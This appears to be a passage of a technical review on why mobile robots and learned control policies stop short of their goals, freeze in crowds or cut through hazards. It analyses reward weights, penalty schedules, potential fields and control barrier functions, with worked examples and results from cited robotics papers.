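In new traffic, the most cautious car avoided nearly all crashes by almost never merging. The paper says the method achieved few collisions "while keeping the success rate high", but its merging figures contradict this at low α. DDPG completed nearly every merge, with a crash rate that would be unacceptable on a real road. A middle setting such as α = 0.6 is a better compromise than either extreme, though in up to 28% of attempts the car still neither merged nor crashed.

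The adjustable policy lets an operator respond when a car becomes too timid, whereas a fixed collision penalty would require retraining. But someone has to notice the problem and know which α suits the traffic. The team leaves automatic selection of α to future work.

### Starting from a successful attempt

Another way to keep a policy from settling on standing still is to show the learner a success before it learns from the penalties to stop moving. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to press a button in a box. The objective rewards pressing the button down and, much more weakly, getting close to it. It penalises the force of any contact with the rest of the box.

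The arm has to approach the box to reach the button, so clumsy early attempts often hit the box. One method in the comparison, which explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters, caused so many collisions that its final policies tended not to reach for the button, even with the normal penalties.

The team then significantly increased the collision penalties, but doesn't give the new values. With these penalties, Domino, an existing method for learning several different ways to do a task, produced policies that avoided the button entirely and scored near zero. Domino requires each policy to earn a minimum share of the best score found so far, set to half in this task. If the best score is close to zero, a motionless arm meets that requirement, so the requirement does little to push policies back toward the button.

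Braun and colleagues begin with a search that varies whole movements rather than the command at each step. Each movement is a smooth curve defined by a few points. The program tests groups of these movements, keeps the more successful ones and generates variations of them. Because a single change can send the arm along a completely different path, the program doesn't have to find the button through a series of small and mostly penalised adjustments.

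The program keeps the top quarter of these movements by score and then trains policies that can react to what the robot senses. Half of every training batch comes from the saved movements, so training continues to include attempts in which touching the button added more to the score than the penalties took away. With the increased penalties, these policies also scored lower, but all of them still pressed the button.

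Both methods used the same total number of simulation steps, including those for the initial search, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. The successful policies scored well above zero, so pressing the button was still better than stopping under the increased penalties. If it weren't, a warm start like this wouldn't help, because further training would teach the arm to stop. The experiment used a fixed arm and five training runs per method, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of the benefit for a mobile robot.

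### Why a robot might wait and then sprint

Some robots learn to reach the goal but stand still for much of the episode first. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) found in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* that discounting caused this.

They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away within six seconds. Earlier methods usually told such robots to match a commanded speed at every moment, which penalises a robot for slowing down before a jump. This team instead rewarded the robot only during the last second of the episode, according to its distance d from the target:

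$$r_{\text{task}}=\frac{1}{T_r}\cdot\frac{1}{1+d^2}$$

T_r is the length of the reward period, here one second. The robot can choose its own route and pace, as long as it ends at the target. Penalties for joint acceleration, motor torque, collisions, abrupt commands and foot acceleration apply throughout.

The robot now receives the goal reward at the same time whether it sets off early or late. Setting off late delays the penalties for walking, and discounting makes later penalties count for less. The robot therefore learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

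A simplified calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an episode has 250 steps, γ is 0.99 and the penalty is proportional to the square of the speed v. To cover a fixed distance at the lowest discounted penalty, the robot has to keep γᵗv constant, so its speed must grow by about 1% per step. By the end, it is moving 12 times as fast as at the start. It covers only 22% of the distance in the first half of the episode.

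Without discounting, walking at a steady speed incurs the lowest penalty. With discounting, the accelerating robot scores better, but it uses about 48% more effort in total. In practice, even slow walking takes effort to lift the legs, so standing still and then running probably scores better than starting very slowly.

Rudin and colleagues counter this with a stalling penalty. At each step, the robot loses one point, before weighting, if it is moving slower than 0.1 m/s and is more than 0.5 metres from the target. The penalty doesn't apply closer to the target, so the robot can still arrive early and wait. The paper doesn't compare training with and without this penalty, so its separate effect is unknown. Later systems use similar idle penalties.

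The end-of-episode reward also makes the goal harder to discover. A robot that stays 5 metres away gets about 4% of the maximum reward, and moving a metre closer raises this only to 6%. The team therefore adds a temporary reward for moving toward the target and removes it once the main reward reaches half its maximum.

The table gives the hardest terrain each method could cross in simulation with at least 95% success. The middle column is for a policy that gets the same distance-based reward at every step instead of only at the end.

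| Terrain | Commanded speed | Distance reward at every step | Distance reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of each step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | none solved reliably | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The test favoured the commanded-speed policy, which passed if it covered 4 metres, even if it then crashed, while the end-reward policy had to finish within half a metre of its target without crashing. The end-reward policy used less motor torque than the commanded-speed policy at low speeds. On the real robot, it jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box.

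Rewarding closeness at every step creates the opposite timing problem, because the robot earns more reward the sooner it arrives. Rudin and colleagues didn't try the resulting policy on the real robot because its aggressive movements could have caused damage.

They argue that their robot doesn't have to trade the goal against the penalties, since it can minimise effort freely as long as it arrives in time. This is true of how the robot gets there, but staying put still scores better if the penalties for the whole trip exceed the gain in goal reward, as in the earlier inequality for waiting.

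The method was also less stable in training. Changing only the random seed could make a run fail. The team attributes this to the difficulty of predicting a reward that arrives late and only if the robot hasn't crashed. Liang and colleagues also limit their task reward to certain times, but they combine it with more frequent rewards.

### Raising the penalties as the robot improves

Robotics teams have used versions of the rising collision penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed for driving, and have applied the idea to other penalties too.

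The aibo team divided training into two stages. In the first, the noise penalties were low, and aibo learned to walk, even if it was loud. In the second, the team multiplied the penalty for foot speed at contact by five and doubled the other noise penalties. Aibo then learned to walk quietly while still following speed commands. The modular-leg project used a weight of 0.2 on its angular-velocity term for the first 200,000 training steps and 0.4 for the next 200,000.

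*Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies no collision penalty until the second stage of training. In the first stage, the robot explores while a separate network learns to predict collisions from its camera images. The robot can therefore learn from early collisions without losing reward for them.

A fixed schedule can still raise the penalties before the robot is ready. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects through a series of planned contacts, starts some penalties at zero and ties them to performance. A robot that completes at least ten stages in an episode moves up a level, which raises both the difficulty and the penalties, and one that completes fewer than five drops back a level. Dropping back gives a failing robot another chance to learn before it settles on standing still.

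*SEA-Nav* (2026) varies the consequences of a collision differently. Early in training, a four-legged robot can usually continue after hitting something, so it may still find the goal. As it gets better at reaching goals, a collision becomes more likely to end the episode with a penalty. The program can then return the robot to a state shortly before the crash to practise the difficult moment without repeating the whole route.

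Several comparisons support learning the task first. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), where a robot has to move one object without disturbing others, training with the disturbance penalty from the start was extremely unstable, and some policies had success rates near zero. Training without the penalty and then adding it worked better. Freitag and colleagues found that their two-stage method beat training on the full objective in almost all cases. The advantage was clearest when efficiency and similar terms had high weights, which is when a policy early in training gains the most by standing still.

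Their method also recalculates the rewards of stored attempts when the objective changes. Otherwise the learner would keep training on old rewards that did not penalize wasteful movement.

Adding the penalties later doesn't always preserve what the robot has learned. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), which tested a two-stage method in simulation only, reports that in some environments a successful policy got worse after the penalties were added. The result also depended heavily on the threshold for switching. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes can destabilise the learner's estimates of future reward, or leave the policy suited to an intermediate objective.

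A penalty schedule can also fail because the penalty rises faster than the policy improves. Under the penalty of 1,000 that Tang and colleagues tried, a car that completes 95% of its turns in 100 steps and crashes on the other 5% averages about −34, while a parked car scores zero. Before raising the penalties, a team can rescore the current policy's recorded attempts with the final weights and check that they score higher than standing still.

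## Why do planners and safety controllers stop short of the goal?

Robots that follow hand-written rules also stop short of their goals, and further training can't help because they don't learn. Many of them choose each movement by comparing only the next possible steps. They stop when every step either scores worse than staying still or breaks a safety rule, even if a longer detour would reach the goal.

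### Where attraction and repulsion cancel

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) treats the goal as pulling the robot and each obstacle as pushing it away. In this approach, called the potential field method, the robot follows the combined force, which amounts to moving downhill on a cost function made of a goal term and barrier terms.

Suppose a robot drives straight at an obstacle, and its goal lies on the far side. At a distance x from the obstacle, its cost is

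$$\text{cost}(x)=w_g\,(x+D)+w_b\,e^{-x/k}$$

where D is the distance from the obstacle's near face to the goal, and k sets how far the barrier term reaches. (Khatib used a different formula for the push, but it produces a balance point in the same way.) The goal pulls with a constant strength w_g, while the push grows as the robot gets closer. They cancel at

$$x^{*}=k\,\ln\frac{w_b}{k\,w_g}$$

With w_g = 1, w_b = 10 and k = 0.5 metres, the robot stops 1.5 metres from the obstacle. Doubling the barrier weight moves the stopping point back by 0.35 metres, and halving it moves the stopping point forward by the same distance. If w_b is below 0.5, the barrier's push never matches the goal's pull, and the robot drives into the obstacle. No value of w_b makes the robot go around the obstacle, because both forces act along this line.

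Whether a small sideways nudge frees the robot depends on the obstacle's shape. The push from a round obstacle fans out, so a robot slightly off the line gets pushed further off it and eventually goes around. The push from a long flat wall always points straight back, so the only sideways force comes from the goal's pull, which returns the robot to the stopping point.

Barrier terms can also keep a robot out of a gap it could fit through. Suppose a small robot is heading for the middle of a gap between two posts a metre apart, with a barrier weight of 2 and the other values unchanged. Each post's barrier term opposes the robot's forward motion with a strength of at most 0.7, which is less than the goal's pull of 1, so one post alone would not stop the robot. Together the two terms reach about 1.4, and the robot stops roughly 80 cm before the gap.

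Koren and Borenstein (1991) listed both problems in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, along with oscillation near obstacles and in narrow passages. A planner that looks ahead can avoid some of these traps, but if its simulated paths end before they get around the obstacle, stopping may still have the lowest cost.

### The nearest permitted command

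A designer could use a control barrier function to replace the barrier term with a constraint, so that reaching the goal is no longer weighed against avoiding obstacles in one sum. The function assigns each state a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller limits how fast the margin may shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the robot reaches the edge.

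A common design leaves the ordinary controller in place and adds a filter after it. At every step the filter finds the permitted command nearest to the one the controller wanted. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, use this form for robots that command their acceleration. For a point robot that commands its velocity u directly, and a round obstacle with centre c and radius r, it becomes

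$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x-c)\cdot u\ \ge\ -\kappa\,m(x),\qquad m(x)=\tfrac12\big(\|x-c\|^2-r^2\big)$$

Here u_des is the desired command and κ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin.

Put the goal at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1.5 metres at (0, 3). The robot approaches from directly behind the obstacle, and its controller asks for a speed equal to its distance from the goal. With κ = 1 per second, the filter gives these speeds:

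| Distance from goal | Desired speed | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 6 m/s | 1.13 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 4.6 m | 4.6 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 4.5 m | 4.5 m/s | 0 |

The filtered command becomes zero at (0, 4.5), the point on the obstacle's edge furthest from the goal. The filter removes only the part of the desired command that would take the robot into the obstacle, but at this point that is the entire command, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

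### When the stopping point attracts the robot

In this example, the stopping point exists but hardly matters. A robot at the edge that is one degree off the line keeps a small sideways speed after filtering, and it slides around to the side of the obstacle in about 2.4 seconds. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, simulated a similar case with an obstacle of radius 2 at (0, 4). Every simulated path reached the goal except one, which ended at (0, 6). (Their system also drifts towards the goal by itself, which helps.)

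The danger is greater when robots near the stopping point converge to it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) worked out when this happens in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Instead of a separate desired command, their controller uses a goal function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It computes the smallest command that satisfies the barrier constraint and reduces V at a required rate. The reduction may fall short of that rate, but any shortfall adds a penalty with weight p.

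For a robot that commands its velocity directly, stopping points on the edge lie where V and the margin m increase in the same direction, so that ∇V = c∇m for some positive number c. (This c is a number, not the obstacle's centre.) Such a point attracts the robot if

$$v^{\top}\big(H_V-c\,H_m\big)\,v>0$$

for every direction v along the edge, where H_V and H_m are the matrices of second derivatives. In other words, V has to rise when the robot slides along the edge either way. The published theorem asks for this in all directions, but its proof needs only those along the edge, and the paper's own example meets only the weaker condition. The same test applies to the nearest-command filter if the desired command points straight down the slope of V.

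The example uses the obstacle at (0, 3) from the table and the goal function

$$V=\tfrac12\big(\lambda_1x_1^2+\lambda_2x_2^2\big)$$

The two λ values are weights on sideways and forward error. For a round obstacle directly between the robot and the goal, the condition reduces to

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}>\frac{d+r}{r}$$

where d is the distance from the goal to the obstacle's centre. Here the threshold is 3. Equal weights give a ratio of 1, so the robot slips around. Reis and colleagues used weights of 6 and 1, and the point attracted robots that started near the top of the obstacle. A robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, also failed to reach the goal. With these weights, a robot that touches the obstacle anywhere within about 66 degrees of the top slides to the stopping point.

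A large weight on sideways error suits a robot that should keep to a lane or the middle of a corridor, but it also heavily penalizes going around an obstacle. The constraint prevents a collision, but the weights in the goal function can still leave the robot stuck short of the goal.

Adjusting the weight p is less useful. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that their stopping point at (0, 6) exists for every positive p. In another example, an abstract system with two variables, changing p moved the unwanted stopping points but did not eliminate them. At p = 0.1, the system stopped at points on the edge of the safe set. At p = 1, it stopped inside the set, away from its edge, about 2.7 units from the goal. At p = 10, it stopped about 0.9 units from the goal.

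### Removing the unwanted stopping points

Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate the goal function as the robot approaches an obstacle. An extra constraint keeps the slopes of V and m from lining up near the edge, so no stopping point can form there. In simulation, robots that started from the same positions as before all reached the goal. However, Tan and Dimarogonas point out that the method assumes some command always satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the robot still stops, but for a different reason.

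Their own method builds an ordinary goal-seeking controller into the problem and makes the smallest correction to it. This removes every unwanted stopping point inside the safe set and one type on its edge, without the extra assumption. Reis and Aguiar (2024) note in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that other stopping points on the edge can remain. They extend the analysis to several obstacles and gradually reshape the goal function until none of the remaining stopping points attracts the robot. However, their conditions cover only quadratic functions and certain kinds of system.

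A simpler idea is to nudge the stuck robot by disturbing its desired command, which leaves the filter's safety constraint intact. Reis and Aguiar object to an earlier method that disturbs the constraint itself, because this could let a robot at the edge of the safe set leave it. They add that a stopping point that attracts the robot keeps it close to danger, so designers may respond with very large safety margins. Larger margins would also close more gaps between obstacles.

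Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Minima, No Collisions*, combine barrier functions with flow modulation, which bends the desired motion around an obstacle. A filter can use this idea by requiring a minimum speed along the obstacle's surface. With a minimum of 0.5 m/s, the robot at (0, 4.5) moves sideways at 0.5 m/s instead of stopping. Xue and Figueroa report that their combined controllers did better than plain filters in simulation and on real wheeled robots.

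The software still has to choose left or right. Either direction works around a round obstacle, but if a wall is open at only one end, the wrong choice leads the robot away from the opening.

### Robots that block one another

Two robots can trap each other in the same way when they meet head-on. Grover and colleagues define a robot as deadlocked when it is motionless and away from its goal, and its filter returns zero while its ordinary controller still commands it to move. In their simulation, both robots slow down and stop at the edge of the safe set because the safety constraint exactly cancels each ordinary controller's command to move towards the other robot.

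In a larger group, a robot stops when the constraints from its neighbours together cancel its desired command, even if no single neighbour would have stopped it. Each pair of robots may or may not be blocking each other, so three robots, which form three pairs, have at most eight patterns to check. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so they have at most about 35 trillion patterns.

Small random movements can break a deadlock, but the robots may fall back into it. Grover and colleagues therefore designed a method that provably gets robots out of deadlock and on to their goals without collisions. Each robot runs it without a central coordinator. They tested it in simulation with two and three robots and on small Khepera-IV robots. Larger groups are harder to analyse, probably because they can deadlock in more patterns.

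All of these robots run the same software, so a designer can give them a shared rule for letting each other pass. The designer can't give pedestrians such a rule, so a robot has to predict what they will do.

### Why crowds make planners freeze

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements.

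Planners usually stop short because predictions of where people will be grow less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose two people walk side by side, three metres apart, towards a robot 60 cm wide. The standard deviation of each person's predicted sideways position grows by 30 cm per second, and the planner keeps the robot two standard deviations clear of both. After two seconds, exactly 60 cm is left between the forbidden areas, and any later the robot no longer fits. If the robot needs three seconds to get there, the planner rejects the gap even though it is three metres wide.

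Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, describe earlier attempts to keep this uncertainty small by replanning frequently or using better models of how individuals walk. These help in the example above, but not if people are approaching only 50 cm apart, because even a perfect forecast of their separate paths leaves no room for the robot. In practice, people usually turn their shoulders or step aside, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take this into account.

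Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, so that each path depends on the others. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) later tested the idea in 488 runs in a crowded university cafeteria. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did.

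This is good evidence that cooperation matters in real crowds, though it comes from one setting. Assuming cooperation is also risky, because the robot may get too close to someone who hasn't noticed it and so doesn't step aside.

### Overcaution before the robot freezes

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the original definition is too narrow because it describes only the most extreme cases. They cite earlier experiments in which robots didn't freeze until there were 0.55 people per square metre, but performance had already worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. In their view, a robot that creeps across an empty-looking junction has the same underlying problem, even though it never stops.

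One explanation for why a robot stops short of its goal is that it misjudges how willing people are to make room. A simulation illustrates this with a robot and a pedestrian approaching a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both.

At a door, a planner that predicts the pedestrian's path before choosing the robot's predicts that the person will walk straight through the middle, so the robot makes an unnecessary detour. Planning both paths together isn't enough if the planner treats the person's flexibility as constant. It then predicts that the pedestrian will slow down before the door and rush through, and it plans an equally aggressive path for the robot.

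The proposed solution represents the robot's and the pedestrian's preferred paths as probability distributions. Each distribution is centred on the path that party would take if nobody else were there, and its width represents their willingness to deviate from that path. The planner adjusts the distributions as the two approach the door. In the simulation, both distributions narrow near the doorway, and the robot and the pedestrian pass through together.

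The threefold drop supports the claim that problems begin before the robot stops completely. The explanation has less support because Sun and colleagues tested their remedy in only one case, which they call anecdotal and which involved no real pedestrian. They also acknowledge that the method needs faster computation and more realistic distributions before robots can use it in practice.

### Steering away early

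A robot may be able to avoid freezing without relying on people to move. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses a camera to track pedestrians and predicts where they will be a short time later. It selects those whose paths bring them closer to the robot and draws the smallest convex area around their predicted positions. If the robot is heading into that area, the robot turns slightly to avoid it, passing behind the nearest pedestrian where possible.

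In one simulated test, a pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1 m/s and then stops in front of it. The robot counts as frozen if it gets stuck or oscillates for more than ten seconds. When the pedestrian started 3 metres away, the robot froze every time with all three comparison methods. From 4 metres, it froze in 81% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method. With Frozone, it never froze at either distance.

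These freezing rates come only from tests with one pedestrian. With more people, the team measured how often the robot reached its goal without a collision:

| Test | Best comparison method | Frozone |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor with 15 people | 40% | 60% |
| Crossing a stream of people | 60% | 80% |
| Five people moving at random | 70% | 60% |
| Ten people moving at random | 80% | 80% |

The paper claims that Frozone had the best success rate in every scenario, but its figures show that Frozone lost in one and tied in another. Even in the corridor, where Frozone had a clear advantage, the robot failed four times in ten.

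Steering early also requires free space, so above one person per square metre the system switches Frozone off and relies on a learned collision-avoidance policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that no robot can rule out freezing without some human cooperation. Their results are therefore compatible with Trautman and Krause, and suggest that in moderately crowded places a robot can often avoid situations where it needs people to make way.

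### Asking people to move

A robot can also ask for cooperation instead of assuming it. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) trained a policy for a simulated robot that can beep to clear a path. A small penalty for beeping at people nearby discourages the robot from beeping constantly. A conventional planner could also include beeping among its actions.

The team ran 500 trials at each crowd size and compared the robot with SARL, a similar learned policy that can't beep.

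| Pedestrians | Reached goal: beeping / silent | Collided: beeping / silent | Ran out of time: beeping / silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8% / 96.6% | 2.0% / 3.2% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% / 92.2% | 8.6% / 4.6% | 0.4% / 3.2% |
| 15 | 88.0% / 77.8% | 11.8% / 6.4% | 0.2% / 15.8% |
| 20 | 90.6% / 70.0% | 9.4% / 18.4% | 0% / 11.6% |

Beeping nearly eliminated time-outs, but with 10 or 15 pedestrians it also nearly doubled collisions. The beeping robot still had the higher success rate with 15 pedestrians, so a designer would choose it on that measure alone, but would choose the silent robot if avoiding collisions mattered most.

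In the densest crowd, reducing the penalty for beeping lowered the success rate. Nishimura and Yonetani suggest that frequent signals don't help when people have nowhere to go. In their simulation, pedestrians within range of a beep always move away from it, but real people might stop to see what the noise was.

### Accepting more risk when nothing is permitted

Uncertain predictions create another problem for barrier functions, because the constraints for several people can contradict each other. Suppose a robot has 80 cm of clear space in front of it and 20 cm behind it, with a person at each end. Neither person is moving on average, but each one's speed has a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m/s. If the constraint lets each gap close at no more than κ times its length, with κ = 1 per second, the robot's forward speed v must satisfy

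$$-0.2+z\sigma\ \le\ v\ \le\ 0.8-z\sigma$$

The factor z sets the level of caution. If the constraint uses conditional value at risk for the worst 5% of outcomes and speeds follow a normal distribution, z is about 2.06. The robot must then move forward at 0.42 m/s or more to protect the person behind and at 0.18 m/s or less to protect the person in front, so no command satisfies both limits.

*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the risk level automatically, accepting only as much extra risk as the robot needs to find a permitted command. In this example, averaging over the worst 12% of outcomes instead of the worst 5% lowers z to 1.67, which permits exactly one speed, 0.3 m/s. At 20%, the robot can choose any speed between about 0.22 and 0.38 m/s.

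This is more principled than abandoning the constraint, since the software takes only as much extra risk as it needs to find a permitted command, and can record the amount. But it relaxes the safety standard most when people are closest. A designer can set a maximum risk level, but the robot still needs a fallback if no command meets that limit. Braking is the obvious choice, although in this example it would leave the robot 20 cm in front of someone who may be walking towards it.

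## Why does a robot cut through a hazard, or fail to move out of its way?

A robot may drive through a hazard that it could have gone around, or stay where it is while a vehicle backs towards it. Both failures happen because, with the weights in the robot's objective, avoiding the harm lowers the score more than the harm does.

### Through the hazard or around it

Suppose a patch of wet floor lies across a robot's direct route. Driving straight on takes the robot through L metres of wet floor, and going around adds D metres to the trip. The objective subtracts w_t for every second of travel and another w_h for every second on the wet floor. At a constant speed v, the extra charges are

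$$\text{through}=\frac{w_h L}{v}\qquad\text{around}=\frac{w_t D}{v}$$

The speed cancels, so the robot cuts through when

$$\frac{w_h}{w_t}<\frac{D}{L}$$

If a hazardous patch is 1 metre wide and the detour adds 6 metres, the robot goes around only when the risk weight is more than six times the time weight.

The break-even ratio depends on the building's layout as well as on the danger. With a weight ratio of 5, the robot goes around the patch if the detour adds 4 metres and through it if the detour adds 6. A team that tests only in open rooms, where detours are short, may never see the robot cut through the patch.

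A robot incurs especially little penalty for crossing a thin hazard. With the same 6-metre detour, the ratio must be above 60 for the robot to go around a live cable 10 cm wide, even though crossing the cable may do more harm than crossing a metre of water. A fixed penalty for entering the hazard avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the width.

A short look-ahead makes the detour longer. Suppose the wet patch extends 2 metres to either side of the route and the goal is 10 metres beyond it. Turning 10 metres before the patch adds about 0.4 metres to the trip, while turning at its edge adds 2.2 metres. With a weight ratio of 1, a planner that detects the patch early goes around it, but one that plans only a metre ahead drives up to the edge and through the patch.

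### Why the robot may speed up inside the hazard

A per-second penalty also rewards the robot for rushing. If it can double its speed on the wet floor without extra penalty, it spends half as long there, and the break-even ratio in the example rises from 6 to 13.

A control term limits the rush but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the objective also subtracts w_e v² for every second of travel. The speed with the lowest total charge inside the hazard is then

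$$v^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{w_t+w_h}{w_e}}$$

With w_t and w_e both set to 1, the robot travels at 1 m/s on dry floor. Raising the risk weight to 8 makes it cross the wet patch at 3 m/s. The detour is better only when the risk weight exceeds 48, and just below that value the robot would cross at 7 m/s if its motors allowed it. A designer who sees the robot cross the patch and raises the risk weight may therefore make it cross faster.

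Hurrying is sensible near a fire or a radiation source, where the damage depends on how long the robot stays, but on a slippery floor or among people, speed usually makes the harm worse. A penalty for each metre travelled through the hazard removes the incentive to rush, and a penalty that rises with speed discourages rushing.

In *Motion Planning for Collision-resilient Mobile Robots in Obstacle-cluttered Unknown Environments*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a risk penalty that grows with the robot's speed towards an obstacle divided by its distance from it. They tested it on a small wheeled robot with a bumper ring, in an area 2.4 metres square with rectangular pillars. The robot took a shorter route through two narrow passages when the risk weight was low, and a longer route through the wider parts when it was high.

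Judging by averages over 20 runs per setting, the cautious route was roughly 15% longer but took only about 1% more time, partly because some of the riskier runs hit a pillar and lost time. On this small course, a robot whose only objective was to arrive quickly would have gained almost nothing by taking the risk.

### A penalty for contact leaves no reason to keep clear

Many objectives penalize only contact, so a path that misses an obstacle by a millimetre gets the same safety score as one that misses it by half a metre. If the wider path is also longer, the step penalty lowers its total score, so the best-scoring path passes very close to the obstacle.

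Ziyi Hao tested this in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* with a simulated robot arm, so the results apply only indirectly to mobile robots. The arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that it couldn't sense. The pillars drifted by up to 15 mm but otherwise stayed in place, so the arm could learn where they were from its rewards. It lost 0.05 points for every step and 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar.

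In some runs, Hao added a barrier term that starts 80 mm from each pillar and grows with the square of the intrusion. Hao trained every arm with pillars of 30 mm radius, then tested it with pillars of up to 55 mm. The table gives the average clearance with the original pillars and the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without touching a pillar.

| Objective | Training runs | Clearance | Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars | Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars |
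|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2, plus barrier term | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The arms with and without the barrier term looked about equally safe with the original pillars, but not when the pillars were a few millimetres larger. At a radius of 35 mm, safe arrivals without the barrier term had already fallen to 69.3%.

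Raising the contact penalty 25 or 50 times was an unreliable substitute for the barrier term. With the largest pillars, all 30 runs with the barrier term still arrived safely at least half the time, but only one of ten runs did at a penalty of 5, and two of ten at 10. A penalty of 10 did cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%. It made the arm better at missing the pillars it had trained on, but didn't reliably make it stay further away. Hao tested only these two values at length and doesn't rule out that a larger one would work.

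Better sensing didn't solve the problem either. Hao retrained the arm with each pillar's position and size as added inputs, and without the barrier term it still hit the largest pillars in 83.1% of attempts. Hao suggests that the contact penalty was too low for a detour to improve the arm's score, even when the arm had this information, but didn't test this.

The barrier term lengthened paths by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres. Some arms also failed to reach goals at the far edge of the target area, and Hao couldn't establish why. Halving the barrier term's weight reduced the clearance to 25 mm. Doubling it increased the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten arms then almost never reached the goal. A weight high enough to prevent skimming can therefore be close to one that stops the robot from reaching its goal.

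### When contact ended the episode

In these experiments, an arm that touched a pillar passed through it and carried on. Hao chose this set-up because, in preliminary runs where contact ended the episode, the arm without the barrier term eventually collided in 100% of attempts during training. The paper calls this "a failure to learn" and gives no further explanation.

One possible explanation, inferred from the reward, is that an inexperienced arm may have learned to crash to avoid larger losses. An arm that stays 40 cm from its goal loses 0.45 points per step, or 45 points by the 100-step limit, while an arm that hits a pillar loses 0.2 points once and then loses nothing more. But the straight line to every goal also passes through a pillar, so the arms may have crashed too early in each attempt to discover the bonus for arriving. The preliminary runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

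### What a small collision penalty can do

A small collision penalty helped in *The One RING* (Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024), which trained one policy to find objects in simulated houses using robots of many shapes and sizes. The original reward gave 10 points for success, subtracted 0.01 per step and rewarded progress towards the target, but had no collision penalty.

They argue that the step penalty already discourages collisions, because a blocked robot wastes time. The incentive was weak, since fewer than half of the episodes were free of collisions. Adding a penalty of 0.1, equal to ten wasted steps, had these effects across 2,000 simulated robot bodies in 2,000 scenes:

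| | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Successful episodes | 67.62% | 66.33% |

Collisions nearly halved, and success fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The comparison covers a single penalty value, so it doesn't show whether a larger penalty would have removed most of the remaining collisions or stopped the robots from finding their targets.

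These results are compatible with Hao's. The policy in Eftekhar and colleagues' study doesn't receive the robot's dimensions, so a path that is safe for a narrow body may cause a wide one to collide. Averaged over many bodies, the chance of contact rises gradually as the path nears an obstacle, so a contact penalty favors keeping some distance.

If the error in the position of an obstacle's edge is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, keeping 2 cm away leaves a 2.3% chance of contact, and keeping 3 cm away leaves about 0.1%. Because so little risk remains, even a large penalty adds little clearance beyond 3 cm. This kind of margin also gives no protection against errors that never occurred in training.

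### Too little weight on time

The opposite mistake is to charge for risk alone. Wellhausen and Hutter (2023), in *ArtPlanner*, describe the route planner that guided four ANYmal robots when their team won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest to explore underground spaces. A neural network predicts the time, energy and chance of failure for each short move. The planner then looks for the route with the lowest total of

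$$1\times\text{time}+0\times\text{energy}+5\times\text{chance of failure}$$

Here, time is a fraction of the longest time any move took in the network's training data, so a 20% chance of failure is penalized as heavily as the slowest move. The team gave risk a high weight because any navigation error could have ended a robot's mission. They gave energy no weight because the batteries would last and energy use closely followed time.

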